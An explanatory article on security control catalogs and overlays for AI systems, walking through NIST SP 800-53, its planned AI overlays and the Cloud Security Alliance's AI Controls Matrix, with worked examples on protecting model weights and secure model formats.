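# Security control catalogs and overlays for AI systems

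## From a list of threats to a control that can be checked

A security control is a safeguard stated precisely enough that someone can check whether it is in place. A control catalog is a long list of controls from which organizations choose what they need, and an overlay is a selection from a catalog, adjusted to one technology or situation. Catalogs have long been used in computer security, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first in 2005. Catalogs and overlays for artificial intelligence are much newer, and several are still drafts. They help security teams decide what to build and auditors decide what to examine.

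Most writing on AI security lists threats, such as tampered training data or stolen models, rather than controls. A threat list helps a company decide what to worry about, but an auditor can't check a company against it, because an entry like "model theft" doesn't specify anything to inspect. Someone first has to turn each threat into controls, and much can be left out in the process.

### One threat, from start to finish

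A list of threats might include "someone steals the model's weights". The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often billions of them, stored in ordinary files. Anyone who has the files can run the model on other hardware, out of sight of the company that trained it, and can retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected rankings from more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research. Two of the ten priorities they rated most important directly concern the weights: processing them only inside protected hardware, and building tamper-resistant modules to hold them.

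"Someone steals the weights" is a threat, meaning a harmful event that somebody could cause. It is too vague to act on because it doesn't specify who the thief is or how the files get out. A narrower version is that an engineer, or an outsider who has taken over an engineer's account, copies the files from the storage that holds the production model. One mitigation, meaning a general way to make the event less likely or less harmful, is to let few people read that storage. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify how many people is few enough. If the company says it restricts access, an auditor has nothing to compare the claim with.

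The control comes from a catalog. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known by its number, SP 800-53, has an entry labelled AC-6(7), "Review of User Privileges". Under it, an organization goes through the privileges of certain users at a certain interval "to validate the need for such privileges", and then removes or reassigns the ones it cannot justify. The interval and the users are blanks for the organization to fill in. An invented version for the weights might run:

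> Every 30 days, the head of model infrastructure reviews every account, human or automated, that can read the storage holding the production weights. The head confirms with a manager that each account still needs access and, within two working days, removes any access that nobody can justify.

The control now has an owner, a scope, a frequency, and a deadline for acting on the result. NIST's wording has blanks only for the frequency and the users, so the organization has to name the owner and set the deadline in its own security plan.

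The values in the blanks matter as much as the control's wording. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, fills the same two blanks with "at a minimum, annually" and "all users with privileges", according to the copy in Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges*. With a yearly review, a company could meet this control even if someone who moved off the model team in February kept the ability to copy the weights until the following January.

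The last step is to specify the evidence, meaning the records and observations an auditor uses to judge whether the control works. For the monthly review, these would be a dated export of the access list, a decision beside each account, and a closed ticket for each removal. A worksheet from AT&T (2018) for a related control on managing accounts shows that assessors typically request lists of active accounts, employees who recently left, and recently disabled accounts, along with system records of last logins. An auditor can then compare these records. Suppose two of the 41 accounts on the access list exported for the March review belong to people who left in early January. Then the February review either did not happen or missed them, and the auditor has a finding that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the company's security.

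Reading records is only part of an assessment, because a manager who approves all 41 names in a minute and a half still leaves perfect records, even though the control is ineffective. NIST's companion guide, SP 800-53A, contains procedures for checking the controls in the catalog, and *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on that guide, lists three methods: examine, interview and test. An assessor would examine the exports, interview the head of infrastructure about how managers judge need, and test the result by trying to open the weights from an account that the last review cut off. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls* (2021), an announcement of the guide's draft, says that assessments are meant to establish whether a control produces the desired outcome and "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork.

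Even a careful review leaves most of the threat in place, because an engineer who needs the access for daily work passes every review and can still copy the files. So one threat usually requires several controls. The table lists four from SP 800-53; the entries in its last two columns are illustrations.

| Control | Requirement, in brief | Filled in for the weights | Record to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
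| AC-6(7) Review of user privileges | Review chosen users' privileges at a set interval | All accounts that can read weight storage, every 30 days | Dated access lists with decisions |
| AC-6(9) Log use of privileged functions | Log each use of a privileged function | Reading or exporting a weight file counts as privileged | Log entries matched to approved jobs |
| AC-3(2) Dual authorization | Two authorized people approve chosen actions | Any copy of the weights out of production storage | Both approvals, with times |
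| IA-3 Device identification and authentication | Chosen devices prove their identity before connecting | Chips that run the model | Device register and refused connections |

To apply the logging row, a company has to decide how to cover reads of model files. NIST gives disabling security controls, creating system accounts and managing cryptographic keys as examples of privileged functions, but not opening a model file. A company that wants such reads in its logs therefore has to define them as privileged or name them as events to record under a separate logging control.

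The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes both dual authorization and device authentication. It was written for a non-profit task force that wants AI laboratories to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers. For operations on the weights, the draft requires at least one of the two approvers to hold the highest of five levels of staff clearance. It also includes a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclosure where the weights are kept, so that the files would stay inside even if the other measures failed. Conversely, a single control can address several threats. The same monthly review, applied to the storage for training data, reduces the number of people who could tamper with that data.

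### How SP 800-53 is built

The catalog, now in its fifth revision, has 20 families, including access control, incident response, personnel security and supply chain risk management. Each family has a two-letter code, and each base control has a number. The base control AC-6, "Least Privilege", limits users, and the processes acting for them, to the access their tasks require. A number in parentheses marks an enhancement, which adds something more specific or more demanding to the base control. AC-6 has ten enhancements, including the review and the logging in the table above. NIST follows the binding text of each control with a discussion that explains it and often a list of related controls.

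The blanks are called parameters. In an "assignment" the organization writes in its own value, and in a "selection" it picks from a menu. IA-3 has an assignment for which devices must identify themselves and a selection for whether this applies to local, remote or network connections. Thiergart and colleagues write in the AI accelerators (the specialized chips that train and run models) inside the weight enclosure, and select all three kinds of connection. Large organizations often set these values once for everybody. The U.S. Department of Education (2025), for example, keeps an access control standard that combines NIST's controls with the department's own parameter values. Parameters let one catalog serve both a payroll office and a weapons laboratory, but they also let an organization write in a weak value and still comply.

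Nobody is expected to implement the whole catalog. A companion volume, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53B, contains three standard selections, called baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. To find the right one, an organization rates how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (outsiders read the information), of integrity (someone alters it) and of availability (it cannot be reached when needed). The worst of the three ratings decides, a rule that NIST calls the high water mark:

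impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A company might rate an unreleased model as high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. The system is then high-impact, and the high baseline applies to all of it.

cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* puts the sizes, counting base controls and enhancements together, as follows.

| Baseline | All families | Access control family |
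|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | 11 |
| Moderate | 287 | 39 |
| High | 370 | 46 |

A separate privacy baseline of 96 items applies at every impact level. The review of user privileges starts at the moderate level, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, so a low-impact system can go without it. NIST last changed the catalog in August 2025, adding one control and two enhancements in response to an executive order on software patches and updates. It did not change the baselines, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page the agency still updates.

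An organization starts with a baseline and adjusts it to fit, a process called tailoring. It fills in parameters, adds controls to address its risks, and drops those that do not apply. If it cannot use the intended safeguard, it may substitute another, called a compensating control. It may also inherit a control by relying on a supplier's assessed safeguard, such as the guards and locks at a cloud company's data center, instead of operating its own. NIST expects an organization to account for every control in its baseline and to record a reason for each one it removes.

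For the theft of weights, NIST's omissions from the baselines matter more than their contents. NIST did not assume that an organization faces insider threats or "advanced persistent threats", its term for skilled, well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. It writes that organizations facing these threats probably need additional controls. A disloyal engineer and a foreign intelligence service are probably the two most likely thieves of a valuable model. Dual authorization, the most direct control against such an engineer, is in none of the three baselines.

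This makes some common advice look inadequate. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers protect unreleased weights with the high-impact baseline, NIST's more general Cybersecurity Framework, or a rough equivalent. That is a reasonable minimum, but Thiergart and colleagues have in mind an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They treat existing high-security baselines as necessary, but think a laboratory must add a good deal to them.

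### Overlays, profiles and mappings

An overlay tailors a baseline once for a whole community, so companies that run language models don't each have to repeat much the same work. NIST describes an overlay as a way for a community to select controls from the catalog, modify them, add guidance for implementers and set parameter values. An overlay for AI could specify that the users covered by AC-6(7) include every account that can read model weights, and that their privileges must be reviewed at least every 30 days.

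NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI systems. Its outline for the overlay on predictive models assumes that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, and NIST (2026) invited comments on that assumption. In October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", the project's name changed to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Documents issued earlier keep their titles.

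A profile belongs to a different NIST product, the Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes an organization should reach, such as managing and reviewing access permissions, but leaves the method to the organization. A profile ranks these outcomes for one context. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft, is meant to help organizations decide which outcomes to address first when they use AI. An auditor would still need a control under each outcome to have something to test.

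A mapping is a table showing which items of one framework correspond to which items of another. A company that already reviews access rights under the international standard ISO 27001 can use a mapping to find AC-6(7) and offer the same records as evidence for both. This saves labour, but the matched items may not be equivalent. NIST warns readers of its own mappings: "Do not assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables". Two controls on reviewing access may differ in the details that made the weight example checkable, such as whose access is reviewed and how often.

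### What an AI system adds

An AI system is primarily software on servers, with accounts, networks and backups like any other. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the overlay project, describes AI security as "closely intertwined" with the security of that infrastructure, but AI systems also have new things to protect.

The assets to protect include the model's weights and its training data, because whoever changes the data changes the resulting model. Prompts, the text that a model receives, include both what users type and the developer's standing instructions, and either may contain secrets. Many products also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches for passages to add to the prompt. Anyone who can write to the store can put text in front of the model. Tools are functions that a model can call, for instance to send an email or query a database. An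 agent, meaning an AI system that plans and acts with limited human supervision, also needs an identity, which consists of the account and credentials it acts under and determines what it can reach.

Five attacks on these assets recur in nearly every threat list:

- Evasion is altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as when a few changed pixels carry a banned image past a filter.
- Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
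- Model extraction is querying a model many times and using the answers to build a copy or to work out its parameters.
- Training-data leakage is the disclosure, through a model's outputs, of information from the data it learned from, such as a private person's address.
- Prompt injection is placing text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and the text may wait in a web page or an email that the model later reads.

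The monthly review of accounts addresses these threats unevenly. It helps against poisoning by insiders. It does nothing about extraction, because the attacker is a customer using the service in the ordinary way, although the loss to the company may be similar to a theft of the weights. A control against extraction would have to limit or monitor queries. The review can address only part of the risk from prompt injection. AC-6 extends to processes acting on behalf of users, so an agent's account belongs on the access list with the engineers' accounts, and a reviewer can ask whether the agent needs to send email. But an agent that obeys a malicious message does damage using access that the reviewer rightly approved.

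### Who writes the documents, and whom they bind

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a White House budget office circular require US federal agencies to implement a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls, including on systems that contractors run for them. National security systems have their own rules. Everyone else may use the catalog voluntarily, but NIST presents the AI overlays as a resource that no organization is required to use.

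The other main authors are outside government. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalog made for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes management standards for information security and for AI, and companies can seek certification against them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's description of its controls. HITRUST, a private organization that began in health care, sells certification programs with its own requirements. All of these are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Usually it is a contract. For example, a hospital or a bank may refuse to buy from a software supplier that cannot produce the required report.

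## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

While NIST is adapting a general catalog to AI one overlay at a time, the Cloud Security Alliance expanded its existing cloud computing catalog to cover AI and published it as the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It is the most developed control catalog written for AI so far. The matrix is a spreadsheet with one row per control and is free to download. It is accompanied by separate guidance for implementers and auditors, and by a questionnaire.

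### From cloud computing to AI

The parent catalog, the Cloud Controls Matrix, covers cloud providers and their customers. It dates back to at least 2013, when the Cloud Security Alliance published *Cloud Controls Matrix v1.4*. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, a later edition had 197 controls grouped into 17 domains, which are much like NIST's families. The current edition, version 4.1, has 207 controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026).

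Version 1.0 of the AI matrix had 243 controls, which the Alliance calls "control objectives", in 18 domains. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) announced it as the basis for a future certification program. The Alliance published guidance for implementers and auditors in October 2025, in *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

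Version 1.1 came out in June 2026 with 247 controls. The Alliance also aligned the wording with the newest cloud catalog, updated the questionnaire to 320 questions, and extended its tables comparing the matrix with other frameworks (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists the Model Security domain as new in version 1.1, but it dates from version 1.0.

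Most of the 18 domains are familiar to anyone who has worked with a security catalog. They include identity and access management, encryption, data centers, human resources, logging, incident management, business continuity, and staff laptops and phones. Only Model Security is new, though the Alliance also renamed the infrastructure domain without changing its scope or controls.

### What each row records

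Beside the text of each control, the spreadsheet has columns for five attributes. Catteddu gives their possible values.

| Attribute | Possible values | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | AI-specific; AI and cloud; cloud-specific | Whether an existing cloud security program may already include the control |
| Ownership | Model, cloud, orchestrated service or application provider; AI customer; or shared | Who has to operate the control |
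| Architectural relevance | Physical, network, compute, storage, application, data | Which part of the system it protects |
| Lifecycle phase | Preparation, development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery, retirement | When it applies |
| Threat category | Nine categories, from data poisoning to denial of service | Which threats it helps against |

An orchestrated service provider runs a platform that connects models to other software.

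Readers can filter the catalog by these attributes. A team concerned about poisoned training data, for example, can select that threat and the preparation phase to get a list of candidate controls. SP 800-53 has no threat column, so its users have to work out which controls apply to a given threat. The labels in the matrix show which controls are relevant to a threat, but not how much of the threat each control removes.

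The threat categories are also broad. They are data poisoning, denial of service, model manipulation, sensitive data disclosure, model theft, service failures, insecure supply chains, insecure apps or plugins, and loss of governance or compliance. Evasion and prompt injection have no categories of their own and would presumably both go under model manipulation, although a company trying to stop altered images from fooling a filter needs different controls from one whose agent reads hostile email. "Model theft" is similarly broad, since it naturally covers both copying the weight files and extracting the model through queries. Filtering the controls by threat category is therefore a starting point, and someone still has to read each control to see which version of the threat it addresses.

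### How much of the catalog is new

Neither Catteddu nor Bregkou gives the number of controls of each type, but the size of the parent catalog allows a fair estimate. Bregkou describes the AI matrix as a superset of Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1, meaning that it contains all of that catalog and more. The additions are therefore

247 − 207 = 40 controls,

or about 16% of the total. Thirteen of the 40 make up the Model Security domain, which leaves 27 for the other domains. Judging by their subjects, those 27 include controls on filtering a model's inputs and outputs, setting limits on agents, and logging what users send to a model and what it returns.

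A control's origin does not determine its type. *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, shows that the version 1.0 spreadsheet labels some controls as related to both cloud and AI and others as related to AI alone. A control on encrypting stored data came from the cloud catalog, but it could reasonably be labelled as both because AI systems need it just as much. The best estimate is that at most about 40 controls are AI-specific and the other 207 are a mix of shared controls and ordinary cloud controls.

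The boundary between AI-specific and general controls is blurred. Bregkou counts SEF-04, on testing incident response, among the matrix's "genuine AI-specific additions" to what another AI standard covers. But the control only requires an organization to exercise its response plans at planned intervals or after significant changes, and any bank or hospital could adopt it unchanged.

The AI share also seems to have shrunk between versions. The cloud catalog grew by ten controls, from 197 to 207, while the AI matrix grew by only four. If version 1.0 of the matrix included all 197 cloud controls, it had 46 additions, compared with 40 now. Perhaps the Alliance moved some controls it first wrote for AI into the cloud catalog, where they are useful too.

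Some of the Alliance's descriptions make the AI portion look larger than this. Catteddu (2025), in *Strategic Implementation of the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, lists four kinds of AI-specific domain, including human oversight and control, but Resilient Cyber's full list of the 18 domains has no such entry.

However, the count of 40 leaves out much of the AI material in the guidance for inherited controls. For example, LOG-07 requires an organization to decide which events its systems should log, without mentioning AI. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) instructs auditors to make sure that logs record access to training datasets or model weights. Users of SP 800-53 have to add that event themselves. The guidance for incident response plans likewise mentions prompt injection and poisoned training data, and calls for model providers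 to have a way to roll back and quarantine a compromised model.

### The thirteen Model Security controls

The table below covers the domain, using the control texts and advice in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download.

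| Control | Requirement, in brief | Example from the guidance for model providers |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-01 Training pipeline security | Secure the pipeline that produces the model | Divide it into segments with controls for each stage |
| MDS-02 Model artifact scanning | Scan model files at each lifecycle step and handover | Quarantine a model immediately after a critical finding |
| MDS-03 Model documentation | Run a process for writing, approving and updating documentation | Compare performance with the figures in the documentation |
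| MDS-04 Documentation requirements | Set minimum contents for the documentation | Twelve headings, including limitations and evaluation data |
| MDS-05 Documentation validation | Check that the documentation matches the current model | Check again after model updates |
| MDS-06 Adversarial attack analysis | Assess the adversarial threats to each model | Review the model's security at least twice a year |
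| MDS-07 Model hardening | Mitigate the attacks that the analysis identified | Add adversarial examples to the training data |
| MDS-08 Integrity checks | Compare checksums of checkpoints | Record checkpoints in a log that nobody can alter |
| MDS-09 Model signing | Sign models and verify the signatures | Verify signatures automatically whenever a model loads |
| MDS-10 Continuous monitoring | Watch performance for sudden shifts | Set automatic alerts for large deviations |
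| MDS-11 Model failure | Assess and mitigate failures of the model and the servers that run it | Set targets for performance and reliability |
| MDS-12 Open model risk assessment | Assess and monitor the risks of open models | "Not Applicable" |
| MDS-13 Secure model format | Store models in secure file formats | Use the SafeTensors format |

Five of the 13 are about documentation or reliability, which matter even if nobody attacks the system. They also have some value for security. If the documentation records a model's accuracy at release, an unexplained drop may be the first sign that someone has tampered with the model or its data.

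In attack analysis, a model provider lists the attacks that could work against a particular model and tests for them. The provider then changes the model to resist the attacks it found, which is called hardening. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that the analysis covers poisoning, prompt injection, extraction and evasion, and that the hardening mitigates the weaknesses identified. The hardening plan will omit any attack that the analysis misses, so an auditor's knowledge of current attacks matters more here than for most controls. The implementation guidance reserves hardening for those with access to the model's weights. A company that rents a model through an online interface cannot retrain it, and would have to ask the supplier for its test results.

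Checksums and signatures detect tampering with finished model files. Suppose a laboratory computes a checksum when training ends and stores it in a log that staff cannot edit. If someone later swaps the file, its checksum will not match the one in the log. A signature also proves origin, because only the holder of the laboratory's private key could have produced it. The matrix requires checksum comparisons at least annually or after a model changes hands, so on the minimum schedule an altered file could stay in service for most of a year. It requires signature checks every time a model changes hands or loads from storage, which would catch the swap at the next restart. Neither control helps if an attacker corrupted the training data, because the laboratory will then compute a correct checksum for a poisoned model and sign it.

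The Model Security domain offers surprisingly little against the theft of weights, the threat that the first section traced through SP 800-53. Bregkou lists protecting weights among the domain's purposes, but none of its 13 control texts specifically requires a company to limit who can read or copy them. Those limits come from the domains on access, encryption and data security, which the matrix took from the cloud catalog. This arrangement is defensible because weights are files, and access control works on any file. But a reader who relied on Model Security alone would miss the most important controls against theft.

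The supporting documents are unfinished, and their treatment of MDS-12 is inconsistent. The implementation guidance marks the control "Not Applicable" for model providers, but the auditing guidance for model providers, released the same day, lists six checks for it, including a review of technical protections for models whose weights are public. A model provider that followed the implementation guidance would therefore have no evidence to give an auditor who followed the auditing guidance. The auditing guidance is more reasonable, at least where a model provider publishes its weights or builds on someone else's.

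### One control from its text to the questionnaire

MDS-13 addresses a well-known weakness in how models are saved. Saving a model means converting it from a structure in memory into a file, a step called serialization. Developers have long used Python's pickle format for this, but a pickle file can hold instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. An attacker can therefore publish a useful model with malicious code inside, and anyone who loads the model runs the code. SafeTensors avoids the problem by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

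The control is one sentence: "Adopt secure model formats and processes for AI model serialization where applicable." It does not define a secure format, specify which models it covers, or list the exceptions that "where applicable" allows.

In its implementation guidance, the Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers to adopt secure formats, such as SafeTensors, and to have procedures that keep models secure while software saves and loads them. Companies that run platforms or build applications mostly receive models from others, so the Alliance instead tells them to verify that a model is in a secure format before loading it into production and to make sure it contains no malicious code. The guidance improves on the control text by giving engineers a named format to use and a point at which to check for it.

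In the edition for model providers, the auditing guidance for MDS-13 opens with a statement that it focuses on orchestrated service providers, so the Alliance seems to have pasted in text for the wrong role. Its six points cover documenting supported formats, checking models from outside, converting between formats, protection throughout the platform's processes, following the guidelines for model providers, and communicating with customers. A model provider's auditor could use some of these, particularly the point about conversion, since a company may receive a safe file and convert it into an unsafe one. But none of them includes checking the format of the provider's own model files.

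The last document is the Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire for AI, or AI-CAIQ. A company can answer its questions about itself, or send them to a supplier before signing a contract. It has 320 questions for 247 controls, so some controls must have more than one. A question that followed the wording of MDS-13 would ask whether the organization adopts secure model formats and processes for serialization where applicable. A company that stores nine models in SafeTensors and an older one in pickle could honestly answer yes if it considered conversion not "applicable" to the old model. The customer would not learn from that answer that one model is still in an insecure format.

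The Alliance does try to get more than a bare yes. The package described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) includes instructions for completing the questionnaire, with rules on ownership, evidence and documentation. The evidence can only be as specific as the control it supports, though, so a careful company would first write its own version of MDS-13. An invented one might run:

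> The production model registry automatically rejects any file that is not in SafeTensors format. The head of model infrastructure may approve an exception in writing for up to 30 days, and the team opens any excepted file only on an isolated machine.

An auditor can now list the files in the registry, read the log of rejected uploads, and try to upload a harmless pickle file. The tenth model would need a written exception with an end date. The company took the idea and the name of the format from the Alliance's documents, but had to add the scope, the owner and the time limit itself. Many controls in SP 800-53 have blanks that prompt an organization to make such decisions. MDS-13 has none, so an organization can easily adopt it as written without making them.

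### Is it too large and too general?

The obvious complaint about the matrix is that it is too much work for a small company. A ten-person company selling a customer-service chatbot built on a rented model would face 247 controls covering data centers it does not own and training pipelines it does not run. If each of the questionnaire's 320 questions took 20 minutes, including the search for evidence, one employee would spend more than 100 hours on it.

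The Alliance does not expect any company to implement every control. In Bregkou's four steps, a company identifies its AI systems, selects the controls that apply to its role and systems, implements them, and assesses the result with the questionnaire. The Alliance also publishes separate editions of its guidance for different roles, so an application provider does not have to read advice meant for companies that train models. The chatbot company's suppliers would be responsible for most of the work on data centers and model hardening.

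This answers only part of the complaint, because choosing a role changes who operates a control but doesn't necessarily produce a short list. The implementation guidance for model providers still covers all 18 domains, from audit policy to the management of staff devices. The Alliance's advice has also been somewhat inconsistent. In August 2025 Catteddu told companies preparing for the first level of its certification program to "establish documentation for all 243 control objectives". A charitable reading is that they should record a reason for each control they leave out, much as NIST expects of organizations that tailor a baseline. That would be good practice, but a small company would still have to consider every row in the spreadsheet.

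The matrix also lacks a counterpart to NIST's baselines, which include fewer controls for systems that could do less harm. A company's role determines its initial list of controls, and the company must decide for itself how many to drop when the stakes are lower. An application provider whose chatbot recommends films would start with the same list as one whose chatbot advises on medication. A short list of controls for low-risk application providers would probably help small firms more than another edition of the guidance.

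The complaint about generality is harder to answer by selecting controls, because the ones that remain are just as general. AIS-11 reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." Many others open with a formula such as "define, implement and evaluate processes, procedures and technical measures", followed by a subject. The Alliance writes controls this way because it wants a catalog that applies to any supplier's products, and because a control that named today's tools would soon be out of date. Detail can go into the guidance, which the Alliance can revise more easily.

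But the guidance is not always detailed where readers most need it. For LOG-06, which requires a reliable time source across an organization's computers, the Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors of model providers an interview and 16 checks on records. No Model Security control has more than nine checks. Security teams have synchronized clocks for decades and could manage with less help, while few auditors have ever tested a model's resistance to attack. A large company can hire specialists to fill in what is missing, but the ten-person company would have to work out its agent's boundaries itself from five words of text.

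MDS-04 is a useful exception. Its text is vague, requiring only "baseline requirements" for model documentation, but the implementation guidance lists 12 headings with several specific entries under each. The entries include examples of inputs and outputs, the people responsible for the model, the dates of major updates, and known security weaknesses. A small company can copy the list into a template and fill it in, and an auditor can see at once which entries are blank.

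## NIST's SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems

Companies that adopt the matrix's vaguer controls have to define the scope, frequency and owner themselves. NIST is trying to work out some of that detail through its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project, which takes SP 800-53 controls that many organizations already operate and adds guidance on applying them to AI. Overlays are a well-established format, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) lists existing ones for industrial equipment, high-performance computing and national security systems, among others.

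NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of one overlay in January 2026. The outline has only 11 worked controls, but they show how NIST builds an overlay and how much an overlay might add to the catalog.

### Five use cases and five volumes

NIST divides its guidance by type of use because guidance that fitted every AI system would be nearly as general as the catalog. The concept paper NIST (2025) announced in August proposed five use cases, and the January outline assigns them to volumes of a planned series of NIST Interagency Reports (NISTIR). In the table, "fine-tuning" means training an existing model further on one's own data.

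| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Forecasting or classifying from past data, as in credit decisions | NISTIR 8605A |
| Adapting and using generative AI | Producing text, images or other content from prompts | NISTIR 8605B |
| Security controls for AI developers | Building models | NISTIR 8605C |
| Using a single AI agent | One system that plans and acts with limited supervision | NISTIR 8605D |
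| Using multiple AI agents | Several agents that coordinate their actions | NISTIR 8605D |

A further volume, NISTIR 8605, will explain the method. For the developers' volume, NIST wants to map SP 800-53 to two of its other documents, one on secure development of generative AI and the other on misuse of powerful models. The developers' volume is the most relevant to protecting model weights from theft, because the others are mainly for organizations that use AI.

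Even a single use case includes quite different systems. For generative AI, *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) separates models that an organization hosts from models that a supplier hosts. Either kind may retrieve passages from the organization's own documents, the web, or both, which makes six arrangements. These differ in who can attempt prompt injection. Anyone with a website can try it on a model that searches the web, but an attacker who targets a private document store must first get a document into it.

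### From a list of attacks to a list of controls

In its January outline, NIST (2026) describes a three-step process that starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST AI 100-2, in which each attack has an identifier, and maps the attacks and their mitigations to controls in SP 800-53. Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrate this with model poisoning, the corruption of a model so that it behaves wrongly, and suggest 11 controls as a start. Least privilege limits which accounts can alter the model, change control requires approval for each new version, and integrity checks can reveal an alteration that got past both. Supply chain controls address models that were corrupted before they arrived.

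NIST then identifies the controls an organization should already have. It assumes that the organization has a working security program and a moderate-impact AI system, and has implemented the moderate baseline.

NIST keeps a baseline control in the overlay if applying it to AI takes extra guidance, because an organization may have a control that doesn't cover its AI system. For example, a company may scan every office laptop for malicious code but never scan the servers that train its models. Five of the 11 worked controls are already in the moderate baseline.

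The outline omits other baseline controls, including AC-6(7), the moderate-baseline review of user privileges that the first section applied to model weights. An organization that followed the outline would still review privileges, but it would have to decide for itself whether to include accounts that can read the model.

The last step is to tailor the remaining controls. When an enhancement appears without its base control, NIST assumes that the organization already operates the base control on the underlying computer system.

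The organization also has to compare the controls it runs with the controls its AI system needs. In the workshop slides, NIST includes this gap analysis in the method but marks it "TBD" for predictive AI.

### Machine maintenance and résumé screening

NIST has reduced the concept paper's four scenarios for predictive AI to two. In the first, an organization uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. The system creates work orders for preventive maintenance, and the organization later updates the model with the maintenance the machines actually needed. In the second, a model scans job applicants' résumés, predicts how well each candidate would do, and does the first round of screening. The organization updates the model after interviews and hires. Both scenarios cover models hosted on the organization's premises or in a supplier's cloud.

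The main security difference is where the data comes from. The maintenance model uses proprietary data, so an attacker would usually have to compromise a sensor or the network behind it. The résumé model accepts files from the public, so anyone can send it an input designed to earn a high score. Its updates also give attackers a way to affect its training. If a manipulated résumé leads to a hire that the company records as a success, that résumé becomes part of the training data.

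The same control can be strong in one scenario and weak in another. NIST proposes to include SI-10(05), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A factory can register its sensors and reject data from any other device. An employer using AI to screen job applications can require a certain file format, but it can't restrict applications to trusted applicants. It would have to rely more on checking the contents of each file and having a person review the screening decisions.

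Résumés also contain personal information, so the proposed privacy controls, including consent and notices about the records an agency keeps, matter more for them than for pump readings. Other proposed controls, such as automatic voltage control and alarms for environmental conditions, suit a machine room. NIST expects users to tailor the overlay further, so an organization that used it would have to decide which controls apply.

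### Three controls in NIST's template

Each entry in the outline states whether the control is in the moderate baseline, when it applies in the life of a model, and what NIST assumes is already in place. It then lists the changes and the identifiers of the relevant attacks. The table summarizes three entries. NIST writes control numbers here with a leading zero, so AC-06 is the same control as AC-6 in the first section. Exfiltration means moving information out of a system without permission.

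| Field | AC-06 Least privilege | RA-05 Vulnerability monitoring and scanning | SC-07(10) Prevent exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| In moderate baseline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lifecycle phase | Continuous | Continuous | Deployment and maintenance |
| Assumption | AI access control may be part of the organization's general system | Scanning can build on existing processes and tools | Ordinary IT methods may prevent exfiltration during training |
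| Parameter | None set | When to scan | None set |
| Added discussion | Limit services, agents and pipelines as well as people | Include machine learning software and model files | Protect and test against extraction of information about the model and its data |
| Attack IDs | NISTAML.011, .013 | NISTAML.024, .026 | NISTAML.03, .031 to .034 |

**AC-06.** For predictive AI, NIST advises organizations to consider giving each training pipeline, each monitoring agent and each inference service (the software that runs the finished model) an identity of its own. The accounts behind them should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources. An employer might turn this advice into a control for its résumé tool:

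The service that scores résumés runs under its own account, which can read new résumés and the current model but can write only scores. The retraining pipeline uses a different account, which can read hiring results and save a new model for review but cannot deploy it.

An auditor could export the permissions of both accounts, then try to overwrite the model while logged in as the scoring service.

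The two attack IDs stand for model poisoning and data poisoning, and the invented control helps against both. Neither ID covers the theft of model files, even though least privilege is one of the main defenses against it. The taxonomy concentrates on attacks that exploit how models learn and respond, while copying files through a hijacked account is an ordinary intrusion. If NIST chooses controls by going through this taxonomy, it could easily leave such thefts to the baseline, which has no special provision for a file as valuable as a model.

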